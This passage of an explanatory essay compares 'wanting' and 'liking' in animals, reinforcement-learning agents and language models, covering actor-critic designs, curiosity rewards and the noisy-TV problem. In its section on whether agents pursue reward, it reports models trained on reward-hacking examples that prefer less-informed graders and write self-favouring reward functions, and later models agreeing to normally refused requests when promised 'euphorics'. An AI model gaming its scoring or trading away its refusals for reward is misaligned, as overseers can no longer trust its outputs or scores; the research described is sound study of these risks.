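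Here an ordinary agent keeps pursuing something its own critic rates as worthless, even though it is still learning, because doing nothing earns no more reward than pressing and the critic's error is therefore zero. If each press carried a penalty, the errors would keep favouring doing nothing, and the lever's score would keep falling. The drinker and the rats at the shock rod suffered heavily for what they pursued, so the actor's leftover preference is a poor match for their behaviour and is closer to a harmless habit.

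Timing is a bigger problem for the pairing. A critic estimates future reward, so its estimate is highest just before the reward arrives. For the robot, the estimate is 1 in the dock room and 0 once it has docked, because no more reward is coming. Liking, by contrast, is strongest when the food is in the mouth. According to the same indicator report, liking is often tied to immediate sensation, while wanting becomes associated with long-run consequences. The critic estimates long-run consequences, so on this point it looks more like wanting.

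The pairing also applies only to agents built with both an actor and a critic, which leaves out Q-learning agents and many language models.

### Separate terms and a single number

In Dayan's account, liking is a shaping term, a provisional reward that later evidence cancels. Of all the pairings, this one best explains how liking for a food can stay constant while wanting for it fades. It fails the persistence test because it doesn't produce wanting that persists after bad outcomes. Liking of this kind is also hard to detect from outside, because Wiewiora proved that an observer who saw only behaviour could not tell an agent with a fixed shaping term from one without it that started with different value estimates.

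Berto, Costa and colleagues (2023) built wanting and liking directly into the reward in *Learning Goal-based Movement via Motivational-based Models in Cognitive Mobile Robots*. Their simulated robot moves around a 20-by-20 grid with four charging stations, and its goal is to keep its battery at 30 units out of 50. They built one model with wanting only and another with both.

The wanting term depends on D, the battery level minus 30. It equals D when the battery is low, 1 when the battery is about right, and −0.5D when it is too full. The liking term is a fixed bonus for being at a particular station, whatever the robot's battery level. Station C has the largest bonus, 4. A robot with exactly the right charge receives 1 on open floor and 5 at station C. A robot overcharged by 5 units still receives −2.5 + 4, or 1.5, at station C, which is more than a robot with the right charge receives on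 open floor.

The bonus mainly changed the behaviour of robots that used energy slowly, and the robots ignored it when survival was at risk. This is a sensible result about balancing needs and preferences, but Berto and colleagues' labels, "wanting" and "liking", are misleading. Both refer to sources of reward, and the robot learns one set of values from their sum. The pull that corresponds to wanting is in those learned values. If an experimenter switched learning off and moved the bonus to another station, the robot would keep going to the old one. The robot also can't show an immediate response to a new internal state, because its training episodes started at random charge levels across the whole range from 0 to 50.

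From one stream of rewards, an agent can compute a value, a prediction error and a policy, which differ from moment to moment. A sceptic who argues that a single reward number leaves no room for wanting or liking, because everything the agent learns comes from that number, is therefore wrong about how many signals there are. The argument still has some force, because in standard designs each signal exists to correct another, so learning tends to bring them back into line whenever the difference reduces the agent's reward. Brains appear to have a mechanism that changes the strength of wanting without going through this correction, and a designer who wanted the same in an agent would have to add it.

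### Does a trained agent pursue reward?

The pairings so far depend on the assumption that a trained agent seeks reward, or at least something that stands for it. Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, disputed this in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). Turner argues that reward changes the policy during training, and that the resulting policy need not aim to get reward.

Turner's example is a robot whose trainer presses a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens whatever in the network led to that action, such as a tendency to grab rubbish that comes into view. Suppose the robot later learns what the button does. If it pressed the button itself, it would strengthen its own tendency to press buttons. But its training has given it no reason to care about that, because it only strengthened tendencies related to rubbish.

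If Turner is right, reward is a poor candidate for liking, because it is closer to the process that alters connections in the brain than to the pleasure of eating. The argument is less of a problem for the comparison with wanting. An agent drawn to rubbish or levers rather than to reward would resemble the rats that nibbled a lever because it signalled food.

The argument applies to training methods that adjust the policy directly, but some agents work differently. MuZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind, learns to predict rewards and searches for moves with high predicted returns, so predicted reward literally guides its choices.

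Another reply is that a capable model might learn to aim for the score. Ajeya Cotra argued in 2022 that training favours such a model whenever the score and the designer's intention differ. Turner accepts that an agent could come to value reward, but doesn't expect it by default. In Turner's example, a robot that happened to press the button during training would be pushed towards valuing reward.

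There is now evidence that models can treat a score as a goal. In *School of Reward Hacks* (2025), Mia Taylor and colleagues trained language models on more than a thousand examples of gaming simple scoring rules. The models then preferred graders who knew less, and when they could write their own reward functions, they wrote ones that gave them high marks. Because the models learned this by imitating examples, the experiment shows that a model can acquire such an aim, but not that ordinary reinforcement learning usually produces one.

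Other evidence supports Turner's view. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, had 20 language models choose between tasks and then carry out the ones they chose. The models avoided tedious tasks and preferred those whose ideal answers resembled what they write freely. The researchers conclude that training objectives don't explain many of these preferences.

A researcher could find out by experiment what an agent is drawn to. They could move the reward from a lever to a button, make sure the agent has information about the change, switch learning off and see which one it goes to. An agent drawn to reward should go to the button.

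### Signals inside language models

Although a released language model normally runs without a reward or a critic, it might contain signals of its own that do similar work.

Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, searched for such signals in several models. They trained a probe, a small network that reads a model's internal activity, to predict whether the model would answer a question correctly. The probe could do this using less than 1% of the neurons in a layer, which the researchers call value neurons. Another small group, which they call dopamine neurons, tracked prediction error. One dopamine neuron's activity peaked when the model found a crucial step in a problem it had seemed likely to get wrong, and dipped when the model made a mistake.

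Silencing the top 1% of value neurons in one layer at a time reduced accuracy on a set of mathematics problems from 75% to an average of 20% across four layers, while silencing random neurons made almost no difference. Recall of facts hardly changed in the one layer where it was also tested.

Silencing value neurons in early layers also stopped the later dopamine neurons from tracking prediction error, which is the most relevant result for the independence test. The two signals seem to belong to one system that estimates the chance of success, so changing one disrupts the other. Neither signal reflects how good an outcome is when it arrives, so neither clearly corresponds to liking. Xu and colleagues call their causal evidence preliminary, partly because the neurons they silenced may overlap with ones that are unusually active for other reasons.

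A better way to look for the split between wanting and liking is to distinguish signals that evaluate an outcome from signals that compare options. *Do bots feel bad?* (Williams, 2026) uses this distinction, which comes from Chandra Sripada, to review evidence of valence (the pleasantness or unpleasantness of a state) in language models.

One study in the review found a candidate for an outcome signal. Han, Chalmers and Izmailov used reinforcement learning to train a small language model to navigate a maze by text, where one emoji brought a reward and another a penalty. After training, a direction in the model's internal activity (a pattern that can be more or less strongly present) separated good endings from bad ones, and right from wrong answers on unrelated questions. When the researchers pushed the activity toward the bad end of this direction, the model's output expressed doubt about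 its reasoning, retracted steps and refused requests more often.

The researchers measured this signal at the end of a path or just after feedback, so it seems to register outcomes. But liking should also train the agent, and Williams found no evidence that this signal does. During training, the reward came from outside the model and changed its weights directly.

Gilg and colleagues found a direction that tracks how much a model prefers a task, which makes it a candidate for pull. Strengthening it made the model choose tasks it would not otherwise have chosen. But removing it left ordinary choices almost unchanged, and strengthening it had no effect in a larger model, so it is at most part of what drives choice. Researchers could apply the independence test by looking for both signals in one model, then changing each to see whether the other changes, but none of the studies in Williams's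 review did this.

### Wellbeing and choice

Other researchers compare what language models report about their states with what they choose. In the Center for AI Safety's *AI Wellbeing* (2026), Richard Ren and colleagues measure "functional wellbeing", the degree to which a model behaves as if some things were good for it and others bad. They showed each model pairs of conversations, formatted as though it had taken part in them, asked which one had made it happier, and built a scale from the answers. They also asked for happiness ratings from 1 to 7, and in another experiment gave models a way to end a conversation.

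According to Williams, the ratings and the paired comparisons correlated at 0.47 on average across 42 models, and agreed more closely in more capable ones. Models were also more likely to end conversations that were low on the scale, although the strength of this link varied considerably. Williams suggests a more mundane explanation for the link, which is that a model that has learned which topics are inappropriate might both end such conversations and report that they made it sad.

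Ren and colleagues at the Center for AI Safety also created images and texts called euphorics. They optimized these only to win forced choices, but the euphorics also raised the models' happiness ratings and made their writing more cheerful. The researchers take this as evidence that the measures reflect one underlying thing.

On the independence test, choice and reported happiness moved together. That doesn't rule out a split, since wanting and liking usually move together in animals too. *Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (2026) proposes that researchers check whether several measures agree before they attribute a welfare state to a model. This is sensible for finding a single state, but it could miss a split between wanting and liking. A model with such a split would sometimes fail the check, and researchers might dismiss the disagreement as noise.

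Some of any mismatch between an agent's choices and its reports would probably be noise. Tagliabue and Dung (2025) compared models' stated preferences with their behaviour in a virtual environment in *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model*. The two were reliably correlated, but more so in some models and conditions than others, and small changes to the set-up altered the responses. A real split between wanting and liking would have to be systematic, with one kind of intervention changing choices and another changing reports.

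*Language Models Act on Hidden Valence* (Berg and Kaiser, 2026) came closer to such an intervention. Berg and Kaiser used steering, which adds a chosen pattern to a model's internal activity while it processes text. They derived the pattern from passages about states such as contentment and distress. A model first wrote several short descriptions of two meaningless "zones" without steering. Berg and Kaiser then ran the same text through the model again, with steering on for only one of the zones. Afterward, they turned steering off and asked the model which zone it would continue in.

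In five of the seven models, positive steering clearly shifted the choice toward the steered zone and negative steering shifted it away. The text was identical in every condition, so the effect came from the model's internal record of what it had processed. Animals behave similarly when they return to a place where they once received a drug.

But the steering had about the same effect when the text described visits by someone called Maya, in the three models that Berg and Kaiser tested this way. The models also predicted that a person who had never been to either zone would prefer the positively steered one. The steering apparently marked the zone as good regardless of who had visited it. That fits a learned value better than it fits liking, which should belong to whoever has the experience.

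In another experiment, one model could control its own steering. It removed full-strength negative steering in about 35% of rounds, compared with 4–5% for positive steering and 7% for random patterns. It rarely gave itself positive steering. After exposure to the strongest positive steering, it did so in 13.5% of conversations, not significantly more than the 10% without exposure.

No separate evidence shows that positive steering is a counterpart of pleasure. If it were, this would be a good outcome with very little pull toward it. The text written under negative steering was also visible to the model, so the model may have reset itself because the text looked wrong.

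None of these experiments applies the immediate-response test. Berg and Kaiser steered the model during the visits and stopped before it chose, so they measured a stored effect. To apply the test, researchers would leave the visits alone, put the model in an unfamiliar state just before it chose, and check whether only the zone relevant to that state became more attractive.

Gioino (2026), in *Addiction, emotional distress, dread of dull tasks*, reports that when models could choose repeatedly between several options, they came to mostly pick the one that delivered a euphoric. Models were also more willing to comply with requests they would normally refuse if promised another euphoric. Choosing something more often after finding that it scores well is ordinary learning and doesn't by itself show addiction. To pass the persistence test, the models would have to keep choosing the euphoric while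 their ratings of it fell, and Gioino doesn't report such a fall.

Another 2026 study, *The Pain Axis*, has a more suitable design. The researchers steer models toward a pattern they consider a candidate for a pain-like state, then offer a button that ends it. Other buttons offer increasingly valuable alternatives, so choosing relief means giving up more and more. In one condition the relief button does nothing, and the model has to learn this from its earlier presses.

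A model that kept giving up valuable alternatives to press a button that had repeatedly failed would show that pursuit can continue after its outcome has stopped. Because the model's weights are fixed, researchers would also have to show that it can learn from earlier presses in the same conversation. Otherwise, it would only resemble the agent that, with learning switched off, presses a lever that no longer works.

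### Wanting without liking in a being that can suffer

An agent that passed all three tests might still feel nothing, and with language models it is also unclear whose feelings they would be. Williams describes research at Anthropic that found patterns in its Claude models that represent emotions such as fear and joy. The same patterns are active whether the emotion belongs to the model's assistant character, the user or someone in a story. The philosopher Jeff Sebo told Gioino that it is unclear whether models that appear to express feelings have them or are playing the part of a helpful assistant.

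If some agents can feel, it matters morally which of their signals counts as wanting and which as liking, because someone who cares about satisfying preferences will look at what the agent wants, while someone who cares about pleasure and pain will look at what it likes. Tomasik discusses both views and thinks even the simple agents of 2014 deserved a very small but nonzero degree of moral concern. The troubling case is a being that has strong cravings but doesn't enjoy satisfying them. Tomasik quotes the economist Robin Hanson, "wanting without liking is hell", and gives drug addicts as an example.

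For a person, a craving that never leads to pleasure is miserable because the craving itself is unpleasant and takes over their life. If an agent's stored value for a lever stays fixed at 1 after the lever stops giving reward, the agent will keep pressing it, which outwardly resembles such a craving. Whether this is bad for the agent depends on whether pressing the lever feels like anything to it, and we can't tell that from the stored value.

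## Curiosity rewards and the pull of what cannot be learned

A reward for novelty helps an agent explore when the task reward is rare, but it can also keep the agent returning to random noise, which teaches it nothing. This looks more like wanting without liking than the robot's trips to an unpowered dock do, because some curious agents never stop seeking out noise.

### Four ways to reward curiosity

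The simplest curiosity reward depends on how often the agent has been in a state. If N(s) is the number of visits to state s so far, a common choice is

r = 1/√N(s)

The first visit to a place earns a reward of 1, the fourth 0.5 and the hundredth 0.1. This works well in a small maze, where the agent can recognise places it has visited. In a video game, almost every screen differs from all earlier ones in some detail, so most counts would stay at 1. Designers must instead estimate how familiar a screen is from its similarity to others.

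Another approach rewards surprise. The agent trains a model that predicts what it will observe after each action, and receives the size of the model's error:

r = ‖ô − o‖

Here ô is the predicted observation, o is the actual one, and the bars stand for the distance between them. The model predicts a familiar corridor almost perfectly, so the agent gets very little reward for walking down it again.

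Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, introduced a reward that doesn't require predicting the future. It uses two neural networks that receive the same observation. One has random weights that never change, so its output f(o) is arbitrary but always the same for the same observation. The other learns to copy that output, and the agent receives the copying error:

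r = ‖f̂(o) − f(o)‖²

The copy is accurate for observations like those the agent has often seen, and poor for new ones. Burda and colleagues tested this on handwritten digits by training the copying network on many zeros and a varying number of examples of another digit. The more examples of that digit the network had seen, the smaller its error on new examples of it. But the reward isn't a true count of how often the agent has seen something, and *Exploration by Random Distribution Distillation* (2025) points out that how quickly the reward fades depends on how the copying network learns.

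The last of the four rewards is learning progress, which is the amount by which the agent's predictions improve:

r = e_before − e_after

Here e is the model's prediction error, measured before and after it learns from new data. In 1991, Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed rewards for both prediction error and learning progress. According to *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021), the problem with noise emerged soon after researchers began to reward prediction error.

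### A lamp and a coin

Burda and colleagues list four reasons why a prediction can be wrong. The agent may have seen too few similar cases, the outcome may be random, the model may be too simple or lack necessary information, or training may have failed to find the best version of the model. Only the first is a good reason to explore. Researchers call the first kind of uncertainty epistemic, meaning that more data can reduce it. They call uncertainty due to randomness aleatoric, meaning that more data cannot remove it.

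Suppose an agent can look at a lamp that is always on, or flip a fair coin. It records the lit lamp or heads as 1, and tails as 0. It starts with a prediction of 0.5 for each, and after every observation it moves that prediction a fifth of the way toward the recorded value. The first look at the lamp gives an error of 0.5 and moves the prediction to 0.6, so the next look gives an error of 0.4.

For the coin, by contrast, a prediction of 0.6 gives an error of 0.4 on heads and 0.6 on tails, which average 0.5. Any other prediction between 0 and 1 gives the same average.

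| Earlier observations | Lamp: error | Lamp: progress from next look | Coin: average error | Coin: average progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.16 | 0.03 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 20 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0 |

An agent rewarded for prediction error soon gets almost no reward from the lamp, but it gets an average of 0.5 per flip from the coin forever. An agent rewarded for learning progress looks at the lamp for a while, then has no reason to return to the lamp or the coin.

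Researchers call this the noisy TV problem, after a thought experiment in which a curious agent finds a television showing static. The more unpredictable the noise, the more strongly it attracts the agent. Suppose the reward is the negative base-2 logarithm of the probability that the agent's model assigned to what happened. Even with a perfect model, the agent receives an average of 1 bit per flip of a fair coin, and 3 bits each time a television jumps at random to one of eight equally likely channels.

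### An agent with a remote control

Rewarding prediction error often works well. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) trained agents in 54 environments with prediction error as their only reward. One version scored more points than a randomly acting agent in 75% of the Atari games. The agents learned to avoid dying, because death sent them back to the start of the game, which they could already predict. When curiosity-driven agents controlled both paddles in Pong, the rallies grew so long that the game software broke down.

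Burda and colleagues suggest that game designers lay out levels so that new sights lead players onward. In a few games, such as *Atlantis*, this pattern didn't hold, and the curious agent did worse than one that acted at random.

None of these games clearly showed a problem with noise, so the researchers created one in a simulated maze of nine rooms, with a reward only in the room furthest from the start. Agents without curiosity never found the reward, while agents with curiosity typically learned to reach it every time. The researchers then put a television in the maze and gave the agents an action that switched it to a random channel. Learning slowed drastically, but with enough training the agents sometimes learned to reach the goal consistently. The task reward could still outweigh the distraction if an agent happened to find it.

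One of the two versions they tested should have ignored noise, because it measured prediction error only in features that help identify the agent's last action. Static on a distant screen carries no information about the agent's actions, so these features should leave it out. But once the agent holds the remote control, a change of channel is evidence that it pressed the button, so the features include the noise.

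The noisy-television problem also arose by accident when Burda and colleagues compared their method, random network distillation, with prediction error on *Montezuma's Revenge*, a game in which points are hundreds of steps apart. Their version of the game sometimes repeated the player's last action at random, so at the boundary between two rooms, the prediction-error agent could never predict whether one more step would take it across. Its error there stayed high, and it ended up going back and forth between the rooms. It scored 400 points, against 2,497 for an agent with no curiosity reward and 8,152 for random network distillation.

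Once the agent with random network distillation had collected all the points it could reliably get, it often spent its time jumping back and forth over a moving skull or stepping between laser gates. Burda and colleagues suspect it did this because dangerous situations are hard to get into and survive, so they remain rare in the agent's experience. A reward for rare observations is enough to explain this behavior, even though it looks like thrill-seeking.

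### Static that is always new

Burda and colleagues argued that random network distillation avoids the noisy TV problem because the fixed network's output isn't random. This argument holds for a coin toss, because the agent soon becomes familiar with the sight of both heads and tails, and the reward for seeing them fades even though the agent can't predict which will come next. TV static is a harder case because every frame is new to the agent.

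*Beyond Surprise* (2023) tested this in a maze where the agent carried the television and could watch a new frame of static at any time. Random network distillation gave its highest rewards for watching, and so did the paper's improved method, though by a smaller margin.

*Curiosity-Critic* (Bhaskara and Wang, 2026) shows the same difference within one experiment, which uses a grid of 30 by 30 cells. Each cell in the left half always shows the same pattern of 200 binary pixels, which the agent can learn. Each cell in the right half shows a new random pattern on every visit. The agent starts in the middle, just on the noisy side, and moves one cell at a time for 35,000 steps.

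The agent rewarded for prediction error spent 11.2% of its time in the learnable half early in training. This share fell to about 0 by step 15,000 and stayed there. At the end, the agent predicted the learnable half no better than an untrained model. Random network distillation did almost as badly when its networks received the pixels, and the agent's share of time in the learnable half fell from 22.3% to 1.3%. When the networks received the agent's position instead, repeated visits made every cell familiar, and the agent spent 52.8% of the final 5,000 steps in the learnable half.

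An agent distracted by noise may still complete its task. In *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL*, Bastankhah, Liu and colleagues (2025) used a four-room maze in which one room added a random number to the agent's observations at every step. They compared an agent using random network distillation with a goal-conditioned agent, which receives no reward but is given a goal and heads for places that resemble it. The agent with random network distillation spent about two to four times as long in the noisy room, even after it had found the goal, but its success rate fell by only about 11%, compared with 8% for the goal-conditioned agent.

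### Rewarding progress

Learning progress is difficult to measure, though rewarding it looks like the obvious solution. The simplest method is to train the model on one observation and measure how much its error on that observation falls. In the coin example, suppose the prediction is 0.5 and the coin lands heads. Training moves the prediction to 0.6, so the error on that flip falls from 0.5 to 0.4. The agent receives a reward of 0.1 for progress, although the next flip is as unpredictable as before. Because the prediction always moves a fifth of the way to the outcome, this reward is always a fifth of the error. The agent will therefore prefer the coin to the lamp, just as it would if it were rewarded for prediction error.

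Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, avoid this by training a second network to estimate how large an error the model's previous version would be expected to make. They subtract the current model's error on a new observation, before it has trained on that observation. For the coin, the expected error is 0.5 and the actual error might be 0.4 or 0.6. The rewards of +0.1 and −0.1 cancel out on average. (Their method uses logarithms of the errors, but the principle is the same.)

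The researchers tested their agent in a three-room maze with 2,176 places to visit. In one condition, a wall showed random pixels. In the other, standing still replaced the view with a random photograph. Their agent visited more places than any rival in both conditions. A second test used a simulated car in a valley and measured how much of the possible range of positions and speeds each agent explored. In the noisy version, one action replaced the agent's observations with random numbers.

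| Curiosity reward | Explored without noise | Explored with noise |
|---|---|---|
| Learning progress | 76.5% | 67.0% |
| Disagreement between several models | 91.2% | 61.0% |
| Random network distillation | 45.5% | 28.0% |
| Prediction error in action-related features | 90.9% | 12.8% |

Learning progress did best when there was noise, but four of the six rival methods outperformed it when there was none. The mathematical argument that the reward tracks how much the model has learned also assumes that the noise has a bell-shaped distribution.

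Bhaskara and Wang estimate a noise floor instead. Alongside the model, they train a small network, called a critic, to predict how much error will remain after learning. The reward is the current error minus that estimate. In the coin example, the critic should settle at 0.5, so the coin gives no reward on average, while the lamp gives a reward equal to its full error until the agent has learned it. The critic can learn its task much sooner than the model can learn the world, because it only has to predict how hard something is. In the grid, its estimate for the noisy half was within 5% of the true floor by step 400.

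| Curiosity reward in the grid | Late time in learnable half | Final error there |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error | about 0% | 7.11 |
| Visit counts | 58.7% | 5.59 |
| One-step learning progress | 32.2% | 2.94 |
| None (random moves) | 42.6% | 2.35 |
| Random network distillation on position | 52.8% | 2.22 |
| Error above a learned noise floor | 70.9% | 1.86 |

One-step learning progress did worse than moving at random, as the coin example would suggest. But random movement works unusually well here because the grid has no walls and the learnable half is next to the start.

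The agent rewarded by visit counts learned much less than the random agent, even though it spent more time in the learnable half. Bhaskara and Wang say that the count reward also sends the agent to noisy cells, which dilutes its learning. That cannot fully explain the difference from the random agent, so something else must have contributed, perhaps the order in which the count-rewarded agent visited the cells.

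The grid is also an easy test for a method that depends on a noise floor, because when the model predicts 0.5 for each of 200 random pixels, its total error is the same on every visit. Real noise varies more. Bhaskara and Wang have not yet tried the method on anything larger than the grid.

A deeper limit is that the noise floor depends on what the agent's model can learn, not on how random the world is. If something is too complicated for the agent's network, the prediction error stops falling, just as it does for coin tosses, so the agent will learn to ignore it. Bhaskara and Wang consider this an efficient use of limited capacity, which is reasonable for a fixed network. But people often study a subject for a long time before it starts to make sense, and an agent that needs to see early progress would give up.

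Some designers reward agents for control instead of learning. Belikov describes one such reward, empowerment, which measures how much information the agent's action carries about what happens next. Flipping a coin scores zero, because the result is just as uncertain once the action is known. Standing at a crossroads where four moves lead to four different places scores 2 bits. But an agent can score well by staying in a small area with many places to step to.

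### Curiosity in language-model agents

Developers also describe some agents built on language models as curious. Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues argue in *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (2026) that most of these agents only vary their output. In their view, a curious agent predicts how its environment will respond, improves those predictions as it acts, chooses actions it expects to improve them further, and keeps what it has learned. Some training methods instead give a curiosity bonus for responses to which the model assigns low probability. This bonus may widen the search for answers, but it doesn't measure whether the model has learned anything about the world.

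A language model adapts to what it reads during a conversation, even though its weights stay fixed. Amayuelas and colleagues accept that this could count as improving a prediction, but they argue that the model doesn't usually choose its actions to get that improvement, and that the improvement is lost when the conversation ends. They propose a test in which an agent chooses between two actions that are about equally useful for its task. A curious agent should prefer the more informative action, and that preference should disappear when researchers remove the curiosity signal.

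WorldLLM, a system described as curious, writes hypotheses about its environment in ordinary language and revises them as it explores. It did best when rewarded for prediction error. The version rewarded for learning progress did worse because progress was hard to estimate, a practical problem that also affects simpler agents.

### Wanting to know without enjoying it

People also seek information that is useless and unpleasant. In 2016, the psychologists Christopher Hsee and Bowen Ruan described an experiment in which 54 students waited in a room with ten joke pens, some of which gave an electric shock when clicked. For one group, red stickers marked the five pens that gave shocks and green stickers the five that didn't. For the other group, all ten pens had yellow stickers, and the students knew only that some would give a shock. Students who couldn't tell the pens apart clicked about five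 on average, compared with about three (two red and one green) for those who could.

Boredom explains part of this, because the students were passing the time and even those who knew what would happen clicked some red pens. But both groups were equally bored and differed only in whether they knew what would happen.

Hsee and Ruan also measured how people felt. They showed people 48 buttons on a screen, some of which played running water and others fingernails scraping a chalkboard. People pressed about 28 buttons when labels identified most of the sounds. When most of the buttons showed only a question mark, they pressed about 39 and felt less happy afterward. This is closer to wanting without liking, because the uncertainty made people press more buttons and feel worse.

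Johnny King Lau and colleagues reported in 2020 that curiosity also makes people accept a risk of pain. They showed people magic tricks or trivia questions and asked how curious they were about the answer. A wheel then showed the odds of winning the answer or, if they lost, facing an electric shock. The more curious people were, the more often they took the gamble. Brain scans showed more activity in the striatum when they accepted, as they did when hungry people gambled for food. The experiment shows that curiosity's pull is strong, but it doesn't show that pleasure is missing, because people may enjoy learning how a trick works.

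In a 2021 study, Lily FitzGibbon, Asako Komiya and Kou Murayama examined curiosity about information that offered little pleasure. People inflated a virtual balloon for money and had to stop before it burst. Afterward, they could pay to find out how much more they could have won. Many did, although the answer mostly made them feel regret and did little or nothing to improve their later play. A further experiment with 361 people found the same result.

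In a 2020 review, FitzGibbon, Lau and Murayama argue that information has incentive salience, much as food cues do. This would explain why people seek information even when they expect to regret it. The competing explanation is that not knowing is itself unpleasant, so people pay or risk a shock to end the discomfort. On that view, they get relief, which they like, but a general question about mood might not detect it.

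In 2005, Jordan Litman applied the distinction between wanting and liking to curiosity. Litman distinguished interest, which is the pleasant expectation of learning something new, from deprivation, which is the nagging feeling of missing a particular piece of information. Someone browsing a museum may like what they learn without wanting it much, whereas someone trying to remember a name wants it badly and is pleased to get it. Morbid curiosity, such as the urge to look at a car crash, combines strong wanting with little liking.

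Animals show a similar pull, though it is harder to tell what they like. Ethan Bromberg-Martin and Okihide Hikosaka reported in 2009 that monkeys preferred to see a cue that indicated in advance whether they would get a large or a small drink, even though knowing didn't change the drink. The same dopamine neurons responded to the prospect of water and the prospect of this information.

Pigeons will even give up food to choose an option that signals early whether food is coming. In an experiment that Jessica Stagner and Thomas Zentall published in 2010, one option led to food only 20% of the time, but a colour signalled at once whether food was coming. The other led to food 50% of the time, but its colours didn't predict the outcome. The pigeons preferred the first option. They may have been attracted to the colour that guaranteed food, rather than wishing to know the outcome. If so, their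 preference was ordinary cue-triggered wanting.

People do not usually get stuck on noise, however. Alexandr Ten and colleagues let people choose among four learning tasks, one of which was random and impossible to learn. The participants' choices best fit a model in which people track both how well they are doing and how fast they are improving. Hou and colleagues cite this work as the inspiration for their method.

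### Does an agent watching noise want without liking?

The three tests need a pull, which here is the agent's tendency to head for the noise, and a signal that registers the outcome. If that signal is the curiosity reward, the agent fails the persistence test, because the reward never falls and the thousandth coin flip brings as much of it on average as the first. The agent is getting what its training reinforced, and the fault lies with a designer who wanted it to learn but rewarded it for being surprised.

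However, the agent's pursuit did outlast its worth if we judge it by the purpose of curiosity, which is learning. The agent kept visiting the noisy half of the grid long after it had stopped learning anything there. One could also excuse the rats at the shock rod in the same way, by saying that the laser gave their wanting system exactly what it responds to.

But the rats' brains also registered that the rod hurt, whereas nothing in the prediction-error agent registers that a visit was worthless. A researcher can calculate the agent's learning progress from its recorded errors, but the agent doesn't compute or respond to that measure. It therefore lacks the second signal it would need to want something without liking it.

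Like the robot, the prediction-error agent passes the independence test only with learning switched off. Bastankhah and colleagues altered the goal-conditioned agent's pull directly, by changing its internal description of one patch of floor so that the patch looked to it like the goal. The agent then went to the patch much more often, and frequently detoured through it even when it went on to reach the real goal. But this agent receives no reward, so it had no separate outcome signal that could have stayed the same while its pull changed.

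The agents with random network distillation might seem ready for the immediate-response test. Burda and colleagues gave them separate value estimates for game points and for novelty, then added the two:

V = V_game + V_novelty

If the weight on novelty changed with the agent's internal state, the value of strange places would change at once, without changing the value of points. But these agents choose actions with a separately trained policy, so a new weight would affect their behaviour only after more training. An agent that chose actions directly from its values could respond immediately, but its designer would still have to build in a condition, comparable to salt deficiency, that changed the weight in a way the agent had never met in training. None of these experiments included such a condition.

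### Learning progress as the counterpart of liking

A designer could supply the missing signal by having the agent compute its own learning progress. Prediction error would drive pursuit, and learning progress would measure what each visit was worth. After twenty observations of the coin, the agent would have a pull of 0.5 toward it, but the coin's worth would be 0. The designer could measure this gap between wanting and liking and use it as a warning that the agent was stuck.

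If the progress signal also trained the agent's values, the agent would leave the noise and the gap would close. It would then explore better but no longer show a lasting split.

Dayan's account suggests a different assignment of roles, with surprise as the counterpart of liking. Surprise is available at once and usually means that there is something to learn, much as sweetness usually means sugar. Learning progress comes later, as nutrition does. Static is surprising but teaches nothing, like a sweet food with no nutritional value. An animal in Dayan's model soon stops wanting such food. The agent that never leaves the static resembles an animal that can taste sweetness but cannot detect whether nutrition follows.

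The human experiments are a reason to be careful about equating progress with liking. Each time students clicked a yellow pen, they learned whether it was live. If progress were the same as liking, they would have liked the shocks, but they disliked them. The agent, by contrast, gains no information and has nothing that could count as dislike.

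## Compulsive pursuit

The curious agent in front of the television watches static for thousands of steps, but every new frame still earns it a reward. Strong pursuit of something rewarding isn't compulsive, even when it brings suffering. Redish (2021), in *Addiction from a Computational Perspective*, cites the gymnast Kerri Strug, who vaulted on a sprained ankle at the 1996 Olympics, and the poet Osip Mandelstam, who went on writing after Stalin sent him to the gulag. People admire both for persisting despite what they suffered.

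### Signs of compulsion

Compulsive pursuit continues after the outcome has lost its value, and as the pursuit takes more effort or does more harm. Cues trigger it, and it can return after long abstinence. None of these signs is enough on its own to identify compulsion, because each also occurs in ordinary behaviour.

Economists use elasticity to measure how much less people buy as the price rises. Demand for addictive drugs is fairly inelastic, but so is demand for necessities such as oxygen, so inelastic demand alone doesn't show compulsion. In a common test with rats, the number of lever presses required for each dose of a drug doubles, from one for the first dose to 1,024 for the eleventh. Rats will press more times for cocaine than for the sweetener saccharin, but when Serge Ahmed's laboratory gave the same rats a choice between the two, they reliably chose saccharin. A minority of rats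 do choose cocaine, and these rats will also endure a shock to reach it. An average over all rats can therefore hide the few that behave compulsively.

Science in the Classroom's *How cocaine addiction can change the brain* describes an experiment on how people respond when an outcome loses its value. Cocaine users responded to stimuli for the devalued outcome more often than other people did, but they responded about as often as others to stimuli for outcomes that had kept their value. When the experimenters then told everyone to ignore the devalued stimuli, the cocaine users still distinguished less sharply between the two kinds of stimuli. Part of the problem may therefore be a general difficulty in holding back a response.

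Habits also persist after their reward loses its value. A rat that presses a lever for cheese out of habit does so because pressing has worked before, regardless of the cheese's current value, so it keeps pressing even if cheese later makes it sick. Some researchers think drugs speed up the change from planning to habit. In *Drug-dominated dopamine circuits spiral addicts down to a cognitive/behavioral conflict*, Keramati and Gutkin (2012) modelled a hierarchy of decisions in which drugs gradually bias the habitual levels toward drug-seeking, while the drug's value at the abstract level stays low. This could explain why drug users describe their own choices as mistakes.

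But habit can't explain all of addiction, because compulsive pursuit can produce new plans. As Redish points out, someone who robs a convenience store to pay for drugs isn't repeating a well-practised movement.

Artificial agents can look compulsive for two other reasons. An agent may be correctly maximizing a badly chosen reward, in which case it will stop once someone corrects the reward and lets it learn. Or it may have learned a goal that fitted its training but doesn't fit a new setting, which researchers call goal misgeneralization. Suppose the charging dock stood under a green lamp in every building where the robot trained. In a new building, the lamp hangs over an empty corner, and the robot drives there and waits. If learning is on and the corner never charges it, the robot will eventually stop seeking the lamp.

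### A prediction error that learning can't cancel

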